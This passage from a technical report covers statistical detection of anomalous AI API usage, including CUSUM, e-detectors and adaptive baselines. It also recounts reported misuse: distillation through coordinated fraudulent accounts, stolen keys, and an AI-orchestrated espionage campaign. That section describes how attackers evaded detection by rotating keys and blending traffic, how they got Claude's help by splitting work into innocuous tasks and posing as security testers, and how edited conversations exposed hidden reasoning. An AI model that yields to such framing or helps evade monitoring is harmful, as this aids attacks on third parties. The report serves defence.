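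Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences*, chose a similar criterion, the probability of a false alarm in each window of data. Their example is a hospital that monitors many patients at once, where a burst of false alarms could exceed the staff's capacity even if the long-term average were acceptable. Similarly, if an AI operator's customers all become busy on the same morning, the false alarms could be more than its staff can handle.

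### Modelling the correlation or raising the threshold

One remedy is to predict each residual from the previous one, as an ARIMA baseline does, and monitor the prediction errors. With an autocorrelation of ρ, the new residual is

u_t = (r_t − ρr_{t−1}) / √(1 − ρ²)

If the model is right, these errors are independent, and the published CUSUM tables apply again. But the correction also removes part of the signal. When the key's usage rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the first error increases by 1.15 on average and each later one by only 0.58. A CUSUM designed for a rise of 0.58, with a run length of 469 hours, takes about 25 hours to detect it. That is no faster than raising the threshold on the original residuals, because correlated hours contain less evidence about the mean however the operator combines them. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*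 (2019) also reports longer delays under positive correlation, for its own method and for CUSUM.

Modelling the correlation is more useful for sudden spikes, as the earlier ARIMA example showed, but it requires the correlation to stay stable. If the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the operator doesn't refit the model, the run length falls from 469 hours to about 75 by the same diffusion approximation.

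Ellens and colleagues model the correlation within a sliding window instead. Their rule compares how probable the window's data are with and without a change at each possible hour. Each hour has its own threshold, so that false alarms are about equally likely at every hour. Stationarity only has to hold approximately within a window, rather than over a year. The method assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution with known correlations, so the operator still has to estimate the correlations and treat spikes separately.

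Raising the threshold requires only an estimate of v, not a model of individual hours. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz multiplied the threshold by √v in their retrospective test, which kept the false positive rate at or below 5%. The same multiplication is not enough for the operator's CUSUM, where it gives a threshold of 8.7 and a run length of only about 90 hours, because the allowance of 0.5 is too small relative to the long-run noise. The operator can either raise the threshold to 13 or divide every residual by √3 and keep the original threshold and allowance, which gives a delay of about 28 hours.

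Estimating v requires a fairly long history. Eight weeks of hourly data would narrow the key's autocorrelation to between about 0.45 and 0.55, and v to between 2.6 and 3.4. A single week would only narrow v to between 2.2 and 4.4.

### Setting the threshold by resampling

Exact run lengths are hard to calculate for correlated data. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) derives equations for an autocorrelated series, but they have two dimensions instead of one and no analytical solution, so the paper estimates the answers by random simulation. An operator can simulate too, using the key's own history in place of a formula. Statisticians call this a block bootstrap:

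1. Cut the residuals from the normal period into blocks of consecutive hours, for example one day each.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a long artificial series.
3. Run the alarm rule on the series and record when it first raises an alarm.
4. Repeat this many times for several thresholds, and choose the lowest threshold that meets the false-alarm target.

Each block preserves any unusual shape in the distribution of counts and the correlation between its own hours. Correlation across the joins between blocks is lost, so short blocks understate the long-run variance. For the key, day-long blocks give a long-run variance factor of about 2.8, close to the true value of 3, while four-hour blocks give only 2.1.

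Resampling still assumes that the normal period is stationary and representative of the future. It also cannot produce spikes larger than those in the history. Eight weeks of data contain only 56 daily blocks, enough to estimate how often a false alarm occurs in a week. They are too few to establish a run length of 240,000 hours, because a simulation that long would repeat each day about 180 times.

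### When the change itself grows or fades

A standard CUSUM is designed to detect a change of constant size, but a thief may start with a few requests and send more every day. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) allows the distribution to keep changing after the initial change. For each recent time when the change could have started, its window-limited CUSUM adds up the evidence since then for the expected pattern of growth or decline. The paper uses the rise of a pandemic wave as an example.

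The method works only if the evidence accumulates fast enough. Suppose stolen traffic begins at 158 requests an hour and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, reaching 16 after 100 hours. The expected evidence, in the units that CUSUM adds up, is about 2.8 after a week and 4.8 after a year, still below even a threshold of 5. Liang and colleagues prove that their rule achieves the shortest possible average delay as false alarms become rare, but their conditions exclude a decline this fast.

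Operators often don't know what a change will look like. In *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022) estimate the mean or other unknown parameters after the change from the most recent observations, then use the estimate in the usual CUSUM update. This takes far less computation than trying every starting point for the change. However, their analysis assumes independent data and a known baseline, so the method doesn't handle autocorrelation or drift in normal usage. Liang and colleagues' main theory has the same limitation, although they discuss an extension to dependent data.

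In *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, Cooper and Meyn (2026) allow CUSUM to add up almost any function of the data that averages below zero before the change and above zero after it, instead of exact likelihood ratios. The usual increment, a residual minus 0.5, meets this condition for a rise of one standard deviation, whether or not the hours are independent.

Correlation affects how much raising the threshold reduces false alarms. If real changes are rare, the run length grows roughly in proportion to e^(υh), where h is the threshold and υ depends on the drift and the long-run variance. For the key, υ is 1 if the hours are independent and one third if their autocorrelation is 0.5, so raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the run length by about 2.7 in the first case and only 1.4 in the second.

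Cooper and Meyn also penalize a false alarm more heavily the earlier it comes before the change. In their example, a warning shortly before a car engine fails is valuable even though the engine still works. Their formulas assume stable statistical behaviour before the change and become exact only as the penalty for early alarms grows. In one of their numerical examples, however, the formulas were accurate even for moderate penalties.

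### E-detectors

An e-detector limits false alarms without assuming independence, a particular distribution or even a constant distribution. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain the idea through gambling. Imagine a gambler who adds one dollar to a fund every hour and bets the whole fund on high usage, at odds that are never favourable while usage is normal. If M_t is the fund after hour t, one version of the rule is

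M_t = L_t(M_{t−1} + 1), with an alarm when M_t ≥ b

L_t is the payout on each dollar. During normal usage, its expected value, given everything that happened before hour t, must not exceed 1. The fund then can't exceed, on average, the total number of dollars added. The gambler therefore has to wait at least b hours on average to reach b dollars, so the average run length is at least b.

A simple bet on the key is L_t = X_t/1,200, where X_t is the number of requests. The bet is valid if the expected count, given the past, never exceeds 1,200. The mean, variance and shape of the counts' distribution can all change over time, as long as the expected count stays within that limit.

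Autocorrelation still matters because the ceiling applies to the expected count given the past. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, an hour with more than 1,400 requests raises the expected count for the next hour above 1,200. About one normal hour in 175 is this busy. The operator would have to either raise the ceiling or divide each count by a limit that follows the forecast, which would make the guarantee depend on that forecast.

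The guarantee also delays detection. If usage jumps to exactly 1,600 requests an hour, each dollar grows by a third every hour, and the fund crosses the threshold of b = 469 in the 17th hour. CUSUM with a threshold of 13 would take about four hours. A lasting rise to 1,158 requests an hour stays under the ceiling, so the e-detector treats it as normal.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the score margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose mean and variance changed from season to season. They assumed only that margins never exceeded 80 points and that the average margin was at most −1 before any improvement. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the rule raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. An operator with little history for a new API key could make similarly weak assumptions, for example by using the key's rate limit as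 the upper bound.

E-detectors control more than the average time to a false alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that the probability of a false alarm within the first t hours is at most t/b. For b = 469, that is at most 36% in the first week, so the 58% in the scheduling example could not occur. He also proves the converse for a slightly stronger form of this bound, which covers monitoring periods of variable length. Any alarm rule that satisfies the stronger form is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) adds a rule for detecting a change in how often a process switches between two states. This could suit a key that alternates between busy and quiet spells, since the spells may become longer without changing average usage.

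### Conformal limits

Conformal prediction ranks past prediction errors to set the alarm limit, instead of assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. If the operator will accept false alarms in 1% of normal hours, the limit is roughly the 99th percentile of the past errors. The method works for any distribution, provided that past and future errors are exchangeable. A shift in usage breaks this condition and can make the limit too tight or too loose.

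*Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, calibrated a limit on short conversations and applied it to long ones, where it was too loose. The limit should have covered 90% of cases but covered 98.8%, so as an alarm it would have gone off for 1.2% of cases instead of 10%. An adaptive version brought coverage back to 90.0%.

The adaptive version comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let α be the target share of hours with an alarm and α_t the share used to set the current limit. After each hour, the method updates it:

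α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the hour raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. An alarm lowers α_t, which widens the limit, while an hour without one tightens it slightly. Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of alarms approaches α for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose.

When alarms are meant to be rare, the long-run guarantee can take years to become useful. With a target of 1% and a γ of 0.005, the proof guarantees that after T hours the actual share of hours flagged is within 199/T of the target. After a year, that share could still be more than two percentage points too high, and guaranteeing accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point would take nearly 23 years. These are worst cases, and performance is usually better. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022)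 adds bounds on accuracy over shorter periods, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the adjustment by also revising past residuals.

An alarm rate can be stable even if the alarms detect nothing. A program that raised an alarm at random in 1% of hours would meet the same long-run guarantee. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, and the share of days outside the limits stayed close to the 10% target throughout. The limits widened to fit the crisis, which is a success for a forecaster but would be a failure for someone who wanted a warning.

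The update can also prevent alarms for a while. Suppose that α_t is at its target of 1% when a thief's traffic raises alarms in three consecutive hours. Each alarm lowers α_t by 0.00495, so it falls to about −0.005. While α_t is below zero, the limit is infinite and no amount of traffic can raise an alarm. Each quiet hour adds only 0.00005, so this lasts about four days. An operator should therefore cap the limit or pause the updates while somebody investigates.

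### How an adaptive baseline loses slow changes

Adaptive baselines have the same weakness, because a persistent change becomes part of the baseline. The simplest is an exponential average (exponential smoothing without the seasonal pattern), which gives each new count a weight w.

Suppose usage rises by s requests every hour. Each hour, the average moves by its weight, w, times the gap between the count and the average, so the gap settles at s/w, where the average also rises by s an hour. With a weight of 0.01 and a limit of 474 requests above the average, a ramp of 4.74 requests an hour never pushes the gap above the limit. At that rate, the key's traffic goes from 1,000 to 2,000 requests an hour in about nine days without an alarm, and it can continue to 3,000 in the same way.

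Changing the weight only exchanges one problem for another, as these values for a series without hourly noise show.

| Weight | Steepest silent ramp, in requests an hour | Time for usage to double | Time a jump to 1,600 stays above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 | 21 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 9 days | 1 day |
| 0.001 | 0.47 | 88 days | 10 days |

If recent data has a large weight, the baseline rises quickly enough to hide fast ramps, and usage from a sudden theft soon becomes part of it. With a small weight, the baseline lags behind ordinary growth, and the alarm after a legitimate product launch lasts more than a week.

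In practice, noise means that a ramp must be slower to go undetected. With a standard deviation of 158, a gap of 474 requests would put half of all hours above the limit. A ramp that doubled usage in 26 days would keep the gap at 158 requests, and about 2.3% of hours would exceed the limit, compared with 0.13% normally. CUSUM is more sensitive. If hours are independent and the threshold is 5, it detects a steady gap of 79 requests after about 38 hours on average. A ramp could still escape CUSUM, but it would have to take well over 53 days to double usage.

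A baseline that also estimates the trend, such as Holt-Winters, can make the problem worse. Once it has learned the slope, it predicts the next step of the ramp, and the gap between forecast and observation shrinks to zero, leaving no evidence of the change.

Some recent systems try to select which changes the baseline learns. *CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) continually retrains a pretrained forecasting model, first using a large language model to classify each anomaly as a passing event or a lasting shift. It leaves passing events out of the training data and includes lasting shifts so that the forecasting model learns them. On a public benchmark, this improved detection scores for most datasets compared with the same model without retraining.

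The judge's distinction between passing and lasting events helps with forecasting but does not separate honest from harmful usage. A thief who keeps using a stolen key produces a lasting shift, which CALM is designed to learn. The judge would need evidence from outside the series, such as the customer's confirmation, to decide whether the shift is legitimate.

### A frozen reference beside the adaptive baseline

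A practical compromise is to run two baselines at once. An adaptive baseline follows recent usage and detects sudden departures from it. A frozen reference, which the operator fits to a reviewed period and doesn't update automatically, measures how far usage has moved since somebody last checked that it was legitimate. The frozen reference still includes the daily and weekly pattern.

During the nine-day ramp, usage stays within the adaptive baseline's limit. It crosses the frozen limit of 1,474 requests an hour after 100 hours, or about four days. A CUSUM of residuals from the frozen reference would cross its threshold of 13 after about two days, when the key receives around 1,220 requests an hour.

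The combination of alarms also gives an investigator somewhere to start.

| Adaptive baseline | Frozen reference | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | Usage resembles both last week and the reviewed period |
| Alarm | No alarm | A sudden change within the old range, such as a return to normal after a quiet month |
| No alarm | Alarm | Gradual growth, or an older jump that the adaptive baseline has absorbed |
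| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change to a level outside the reviewed range |

The frozen reference leads to more investigations, because honest customers' usage grows. If the key's usage rises by 50 requests an hour each month, its average exceeds the reference by half a standard deviation after about seven weeks, and the CUSUM then starts to raise alarms regularly. If all 10,000 keys grew like this and each alarm led to a review, the operator would need to do about 200 reviews a day. Reviewing a key only when its usage is 50% above the reference would reduce this to about 33 a day, but would let a thief take up to 500 requests an hour without triggering a review. The operator can focus reviews on the accounts with the largest potential losses, and compare the growth of smaller accounts with that of similar customers.

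The two baselines have to share one false-alarm budget. Reviews of alarms caused by legitimate growth in usage need a separate allowance, because the formulas for false alarms assume that nothing has changed.

### Resetting the reference after a known change

After a product launch or a migration to a new model, the frozen reference describes a situation that no longer exists. The operator then has to replace it, but an alarm alone is not a sufficient reason. Otherwise the reference would become a slow adaptive baseline, and every theft that lasted long enough would become part of it. A reviewed reset could work as follows:

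1. Record the event, its date and the series it should affect, if possible before it happens.
2. Confirm the cause with evidence from outside the series, such as a release record or a conversation with the customer.
3. Collect data from after the event, and meanwhile keep a temporary upper limit based on what the customer expects.
4. Check the new period for misuse, fit a new reference to it, recalculate the threshold and restart the CUSUM from zero.
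5. Keep the old reference, so that later reviewers can see the total change across several resets.

Step 3 matters because the data that triggered an alarm make the change look larger than it is. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated series of 100 values with a rise of half a standard deviation in the middle. Their test detected the rise only about half the time, and the estimated rise was on average 62% too large. With that error, a real increase of 79 requests an hour would be estimated as 128, and a reference based on that estimate would be too high.

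The operator should reset the reference only for the series that the event explains. A product launch can explain why a key receives 3,000 requests an hour instead of 1,000, but it may not explain why prompts became four times as long or why requests now arrive evenly through the night. The operator should therefore keep the old references for prompt length and time of day until someone confirms those changes too. Further defences are needed against someone who designs gradual increases to pass each review.

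## Recognising misuse by customers and stolen accounts

Misuse is one possible explanation for an alarm once an investigator has ruled out launches and ordinary growth. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the fullest accounts of misuse. They cover three kinds, and honest customers can produce logs similar to each.

| Misuse | Change in the log | Where it shows | Innocent events that look similar | Evidence that can settle it |
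|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass copying of a model's outputs | Many accounts send similar requests at the same times | A group of linked accounts | A product with fixed instructions, authorised copying, model testing | Prompt text, payment and network records, identity checks |
| Use of a stolen key | New volume, hours, models or prompt lengths on an existing key | The key | A product launch, a new AI agent, a new office abroad | The owner's confirmation, traffic after the owner replaces the key |
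| Automated cyber operations | Long runs of rapid requests, with large inputs and short answers | An account or a series of sessions | Coding agents, document analysis, authorised security tests | Prompt text, confirmation from the organisations under attack |

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller models that run on phones or cost less, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Other developers do it without permission, often in breach of the provider's terms.

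In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, as many requests as the invented API key sends in 40 minutes.

The average combines companies with very different usage. Moonshot AI generated over 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 per account. MiniMax generated over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek over 150,000.

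The campaigns grew during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. For some of the traffic, it also gave the number of accounts, which allows a rough estimate of average activity per account.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
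|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 6 |

The last column assumes that every account was active throughout, so accounts active for less time sent more per day than it shows. By comparison, the invented key sends 24,000 requests a day. An initial limit of 1,420 requests an hour, like the one calculated earlier for a new key, would have missed any account whose traffic matched these averages. The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own.

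A single request, like a single account, often reveals little about misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* describes a distillation query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one and concludes that only restricting access can fully solve the problem. That description is largely true of a single query. The sample prompt that Anthropic published in February asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning, which many honest customers also want. Such prompts were suspicious because variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

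### Signals that link accounts

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It took these as signs of load balancing, in which a program spreads work across many accounts to increase throughput and avoid detection.

Matching activity times are evidence of coordination only after the operator has removed the daily cycle. Suppose two accounts are each active in 36 of the day's 144 ten-minute intervals. If their activity is unrelated, they overlap in about 9 intervals. If both belong to people who work the same twelve hours, they overlap in about 18. If one program uses them together, they can overlap in all 36. An operator who ignored the daily cycle would expect an overlap of 9 and would mistake shared working hours for coordination.

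Load balancing can also make accounts' request counts too similar. If 100 unrelated accounts each average 36 requests an hour, their hourly counts should have a standard deviation of at least 6, and usually more because of overdispersion. A program that sends each request to the next account in turn would give every account almost exactly 36. An alarm triggered only by high counts would not detect this.

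Coincidences are common when an operator compares many accounts. With 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, so a match with a one-in-a-million chance would occur about 50 times by accident. A shared payment card narrows the search, although a company that pays for its employees' accounts also uses one card. Accounts are more suspicious if they share a card, are active at the same times and are under unrelated names.

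Synchronised timing is a less general signal than the DeepSeek case suggests. DeepSeek's exchanges made up about 1% of the total Anthropic reported in February, and Anthropic doesn't report synchronised timing for the two larger campaigns. It says Moonshot's use of several types of account made its campaign harder to recognise as coordinated.

The other signals in the February account are repetition and a narrow focus, for example on coding or tool use. Both are easiest to see in the text, but they can leave traces in metadata. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added to each request a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. If that prompt had 600 tokens, every request would have had at least 600, and answers would have been longer because they included the reasoning. A legitimate product with fixed instructions can produce the same pattern, so the operator has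 to read the instructions to tell the two cases apart.

Grouping accounts makes a whole campaign visible, and pooled counts accumulate statistical evidence faster. Grouping also helps when the accounts keep changing. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Only the combined total would have shown that the activity was continuing, as when a customer replaces its keys.

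A group can still contain unrelated traffic. Anthropic describes a proxy service, a business that resells access to models, with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic also found that even a single account can serve many people. One account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One of those customers used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A baseline for that account would have combined the habits of all its customers, so an hour of one customer's work could easily have gone unnoticed.

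Links between accounts can also expose misuse that looks harmless in each conversation. A Chinese company used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, and the profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service and no single exchange revealed the deception. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, so Anthropic could often act against them using its general measures against account abuse.

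Some copying leaves few signs that any of these methods could detect. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Those requests came from real people, so they presumably varied as much as ordinary usage and followed a normal daily rhythm. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. In that case the copying happened after the requests, so nothing in the original usage would have revealed it.

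Anthropic does not disclose in its reports whether a fitted time-series model first flagged any of these campaigns. In February, it mentioned classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting (recognising users by their habits) and tools for detecting coordinated accounts. Any of these could include a baseline of normal usage, but the description is too general to tell.

### When half the traffic moves to a new model

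When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a shift would stand out on an ordinary day, but honest customers also try new models at launch, and a careful operator has already widened the alarm limits to allow for that.

Comparing an account with similar customers on the same day works better. Suppose those customers moved an average of 15% of their requests to the new model, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An account that moved 48% would be 2.2 standard deviations above the average, which could just mean that its developer was eager to switch. But if several hundred supposedly unrelated accounts all moved between 47% and 49%, the most likely explanation would be that the same person or group controlled them. An investigator would still need to rule out a legitimate routing service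 that had changed its default model.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of its other customers' requests moved that day, so outsiders can't judge how unusual MiniMax's switch was. Anthropic attributed the traffic to MiniMax through request metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. It doesn't claim that the switch revealed the campaign.

In another case, most of Xiaomi's requests began just as a free trial of its own model was ending, and Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi had used the trial to collect conversations to replay through Claude. A match in timing with a public event is useful supporting evidence but weak on its own, because AI companies make announcements so often that many unrelated changes in usage will coincide with one.

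### Defences based on content and access rules

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cited early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. These are the steps Claude writes before its answer, and they are especially valuable for training another model.

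Most of the defences don't require a baseline of usage.

| Defence | What it checks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved thinking | Whether somebody has edited the earlier conversation | Access rule |
| Limits on moving reasoning between accounts | Whether the same or a linked account created it | Access rule |
| Two-stage classifier | Whether a request tries to extract reasoning | Content |
| Identity checks | Whether a suspected user can verify who they are | Access rule, which usage patterns may trigger |
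| Search for proxy networks | Timing, payment and other links between accounts | Usage patterns and account records |

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from them. Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* explains that users could edit the conversation before such a block and get Claude to print the hidden reasoning. The API now returns an error if the system prompt, the available tools or the earlier messages have changed. This check applies to every account on the two newest models the page names, but on several others it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.

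This check works on a customer's first conversation and does not require usage to be stationary, but it affects honest customers whose software shortens long conversations or changes the tools partway through. They can drop the affected blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens. The check can therefore cause a regime change in legitimate usage, so an operator should record its start date, as it would for a product launch.

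The classifier depends on the content of exchanges. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, it has two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar design for blocking harmful content. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that uses more compute examines only those the first flags. The first can have a higher false-alarm rate because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. For example, if the first stage flags 5% of honest exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%.

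Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its distillation classifier, but neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune says what this is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of requests, a customer who makes 24,000 ordinary requests a day could have up to 24 of them wrongly blocked. If it is a percentage of accounts, up to 10 in every 10,000 honest accounts would be affected. Errors may also be concentrated among customers who ask for detailed reasoning for legitimate purposes. They may have to pay for these errors, since KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September.

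The 90 to 99% reduction is also Anthropic's own measurement, and KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited it. The company can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose it recognised 100 million extracted tokens a day before the change and 5 million afterwards, a fall of 95%. If distillers had found a new method that extracted 20 million tokens a day unnoticed, the real fall would be at most 75%. Distillers may also have moved to other providers.

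The claimed reduction reveals little about how well usage patterns work, because Anthropic introduced several defences and the published figure combines their effects. Usage patterns do seem to help with enforcement. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic combines signals such as wording, payment methods and the pace of requests, and that some bans came less than two hours after an operation began. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times, but the news reports don't give the share that usage patterns helped to find.

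### Stolen API keys

A stolen key, unlike a fraudulent account, usually has a history of legitimate usage. The provider logs the thief's requests together with the owner's and attributes both to the owner. Anthropic reports that criminals find keys in public code, mobile apps and container images (packaged software), or steal them from customers' computers.

A thief's use of a stolen key may differ from the owner's even when it adds little volume. If the key normally serves a customer support chatbot, an attack agent using it could send longer prompts, call different models and be active at unusual hours. According to Anthropic, thieves also test keys in batches before using or selling them, so a few tiny requests from an unfamiliar network might be an early warning, although developers send test requests too.

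In one case, criminals associated with the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If they had added 158 requests an hour to the invented key, CUSUM with a threshold of 11.2 would have raised an alarm after about a day on average, assuming the hourly counts are independent. The real thieves may have added too little traffic to detect, or perhaps nobody was monitoring the key this way. Anthropic doesn't disclose how the theft was discovered or whether a time-series model was involved.

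Another attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist, deliberately blended in with legitimate users during a month-long campaign against European political organisations, run entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic says the attacker's software rotated between keys, which mixed its traffic with the owners' traffic. If such a program divided 400 requests an hour equally among 20 keys like the one in the invented example, each key would gain 20 requests an hour, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. An alarm on each key's volume would be very unlikely to detect the theft within a month.

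Night-time activity is also becoming a less reliable sign of account theft. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running AI agents continuously. Its agents can use far more tokens than a typical chatbot user and sometimes run all day and night. A customer who installs one on a Friday may produce heavy weekend usage that looks like theft.

If the customer can't tell whether the traffic is its own, replacing the key can test this. The customer updates all its software to use the new key, and the operator logs any requests that still arrive with the old one. If these requests persist, they come either from the thief or from software the customer forgot to update, and the operator can often tell which from network records.

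The test fails if the thief can steal the new key as well. Anthropic describes malware, disguised as AI software, that stayed on victims' computers and kept sending new login credentials to the thieves after the old ones had stopped working. If suspicious traffic moves to the new key along with the owner's traffic, it could therefore be legitimate, or the owner's computer could still be infected.

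### Automated cyber operations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, a programming tool, to find weaknesses in networks, steal passwords and analyse stolen data. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

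A usage log could show two features of the operation. It made thousands of requests at its peak, at a sustained rate of several per second, and Claude received far more data than it produced as text. Anthropic took this imbalance as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information without writing explanations for people to read. From the pace, volume and pattern of activity, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

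The way a person and a model divide the work could also show up in the log, as long runs of automated requests between short human decisions. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, while a person spent only 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

Legitimate software can produce all of these patterns. Three requests a second is 10,800 an hour, far more than a person could type but normal for a large customer's application. The request rate is therefore more informative on an account that one person normally uses than on a busy API key. A program that searches contracts for a particular clause also reads a lot and writes little, and coding agents often work for hours between instructions.

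The text was not conclusive either, because the attackers split the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms testing clients' defences. An investigator would need to connect the tasks across sessions and ask the organisations concerned whether they had authorised a test.

Anthropic states that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection" but does not explain how. The rapid requests may have set off a usage alarm, or a content classifier may have flagged enough of them over time. No source discloses whether a fitted time-series model raised the first alarm. Anthropic used request rates to reconstruct the attack, which is easier than using them to find it amid all other customers' usage. The company was still prototyping early detection systems for autonomous cyberattacks when it published its account.

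Later operations relied even less on continuous human attention. In September 2026, Anthropic described Chinese-speaking operators whose systems for finding software vulnerabilities and collecting information kept running unattended. Thirteen of the agents collected documents on a schedule, so their timing might look no different from that of the scheduled jobs many honest businesses run.

### The privacy cost of linking accounts

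To find a few groups of fraudulent accounts, an operator has to compare payment details, network addresses and activity times across many honest customers. These comparisons can reveal who people are. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, and it matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods could identify a journalist who keeps a separate account for a confidential investigation.

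Wrongly linking accounts can harm several people at once. Freelancers in a shared office may use the same internet connection and work similar hours. If one of them breaks the rules and the operator treats the office as one group, the others could lose access too. An operator should therefore require evidence about each account before banning it, even if the group is suspicious.

Investigating a group can also expose people who never chose to use the service. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude, often without those users' knowledge. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses, company data or working passwords. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This can help them recognise the same attackers, but it also means that more organisations hold information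 about an account.

Keeping less data makes investigations harder. In its discussion of biological misuse, Anthropic argues that safe access requires signals about accounts and institutions, as well as enough retained data to identify abuse. That argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't show that the operator must keep equally detailed records for every customer, or keep them all for the same length of time.

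An operator can reduce the loss of privacy by using links that customers have declared themselves, such as accounts under the same parent organisation. For other accounts, it can replace card numbers and network addresses with keyed codes, so analysts can see that two accounts match without seeing the underlying details. Analysts can compare activity times under random account numbers, with names available only to an investigator who has found several independent signs of coordination. The data would still not be anonymous, but an analyst would see fewer people's identities during a routine search.

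## Telling drift, faults and sabotage apart inside the system

An alarm can also come from a change in the system itself, such as a failing processor, a new software release or a program that diverts computing power, even if customers' behavior has not changed. The investigator therefore has to examine the machines, their settings and the model's outputs.

### A diagnostic order

It makes sense to start with checks that take little effort and could make later ones unnecessary. For example, if the definition of a log field has changed, there is no need to compare processors.

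| Step | Pattern | Candidate causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the logging | One field jumps or disappears while independent records, such as bills, stay the same | New field definition, broken log collector, duplicate records |
| 2. Check releases and configuration | The change begins just after a release or a new setting | The release, a mistaken setting, an unauthorised edit |
| 3. Separate traffic from work per request | Requests rise, and computing per token stays the same | Growth or customer misuse |
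| | Tokens per request rise, and computing per token stays the same | New tasks, longer built-in instructions |
| | Only computing per token rises | Slower hardware, less efficient software, work unrelated to requests |
| 4. Compare instances | One instance slows while its neighbours don't | Failing or throttled processor, another program on the machine, uneven routing |
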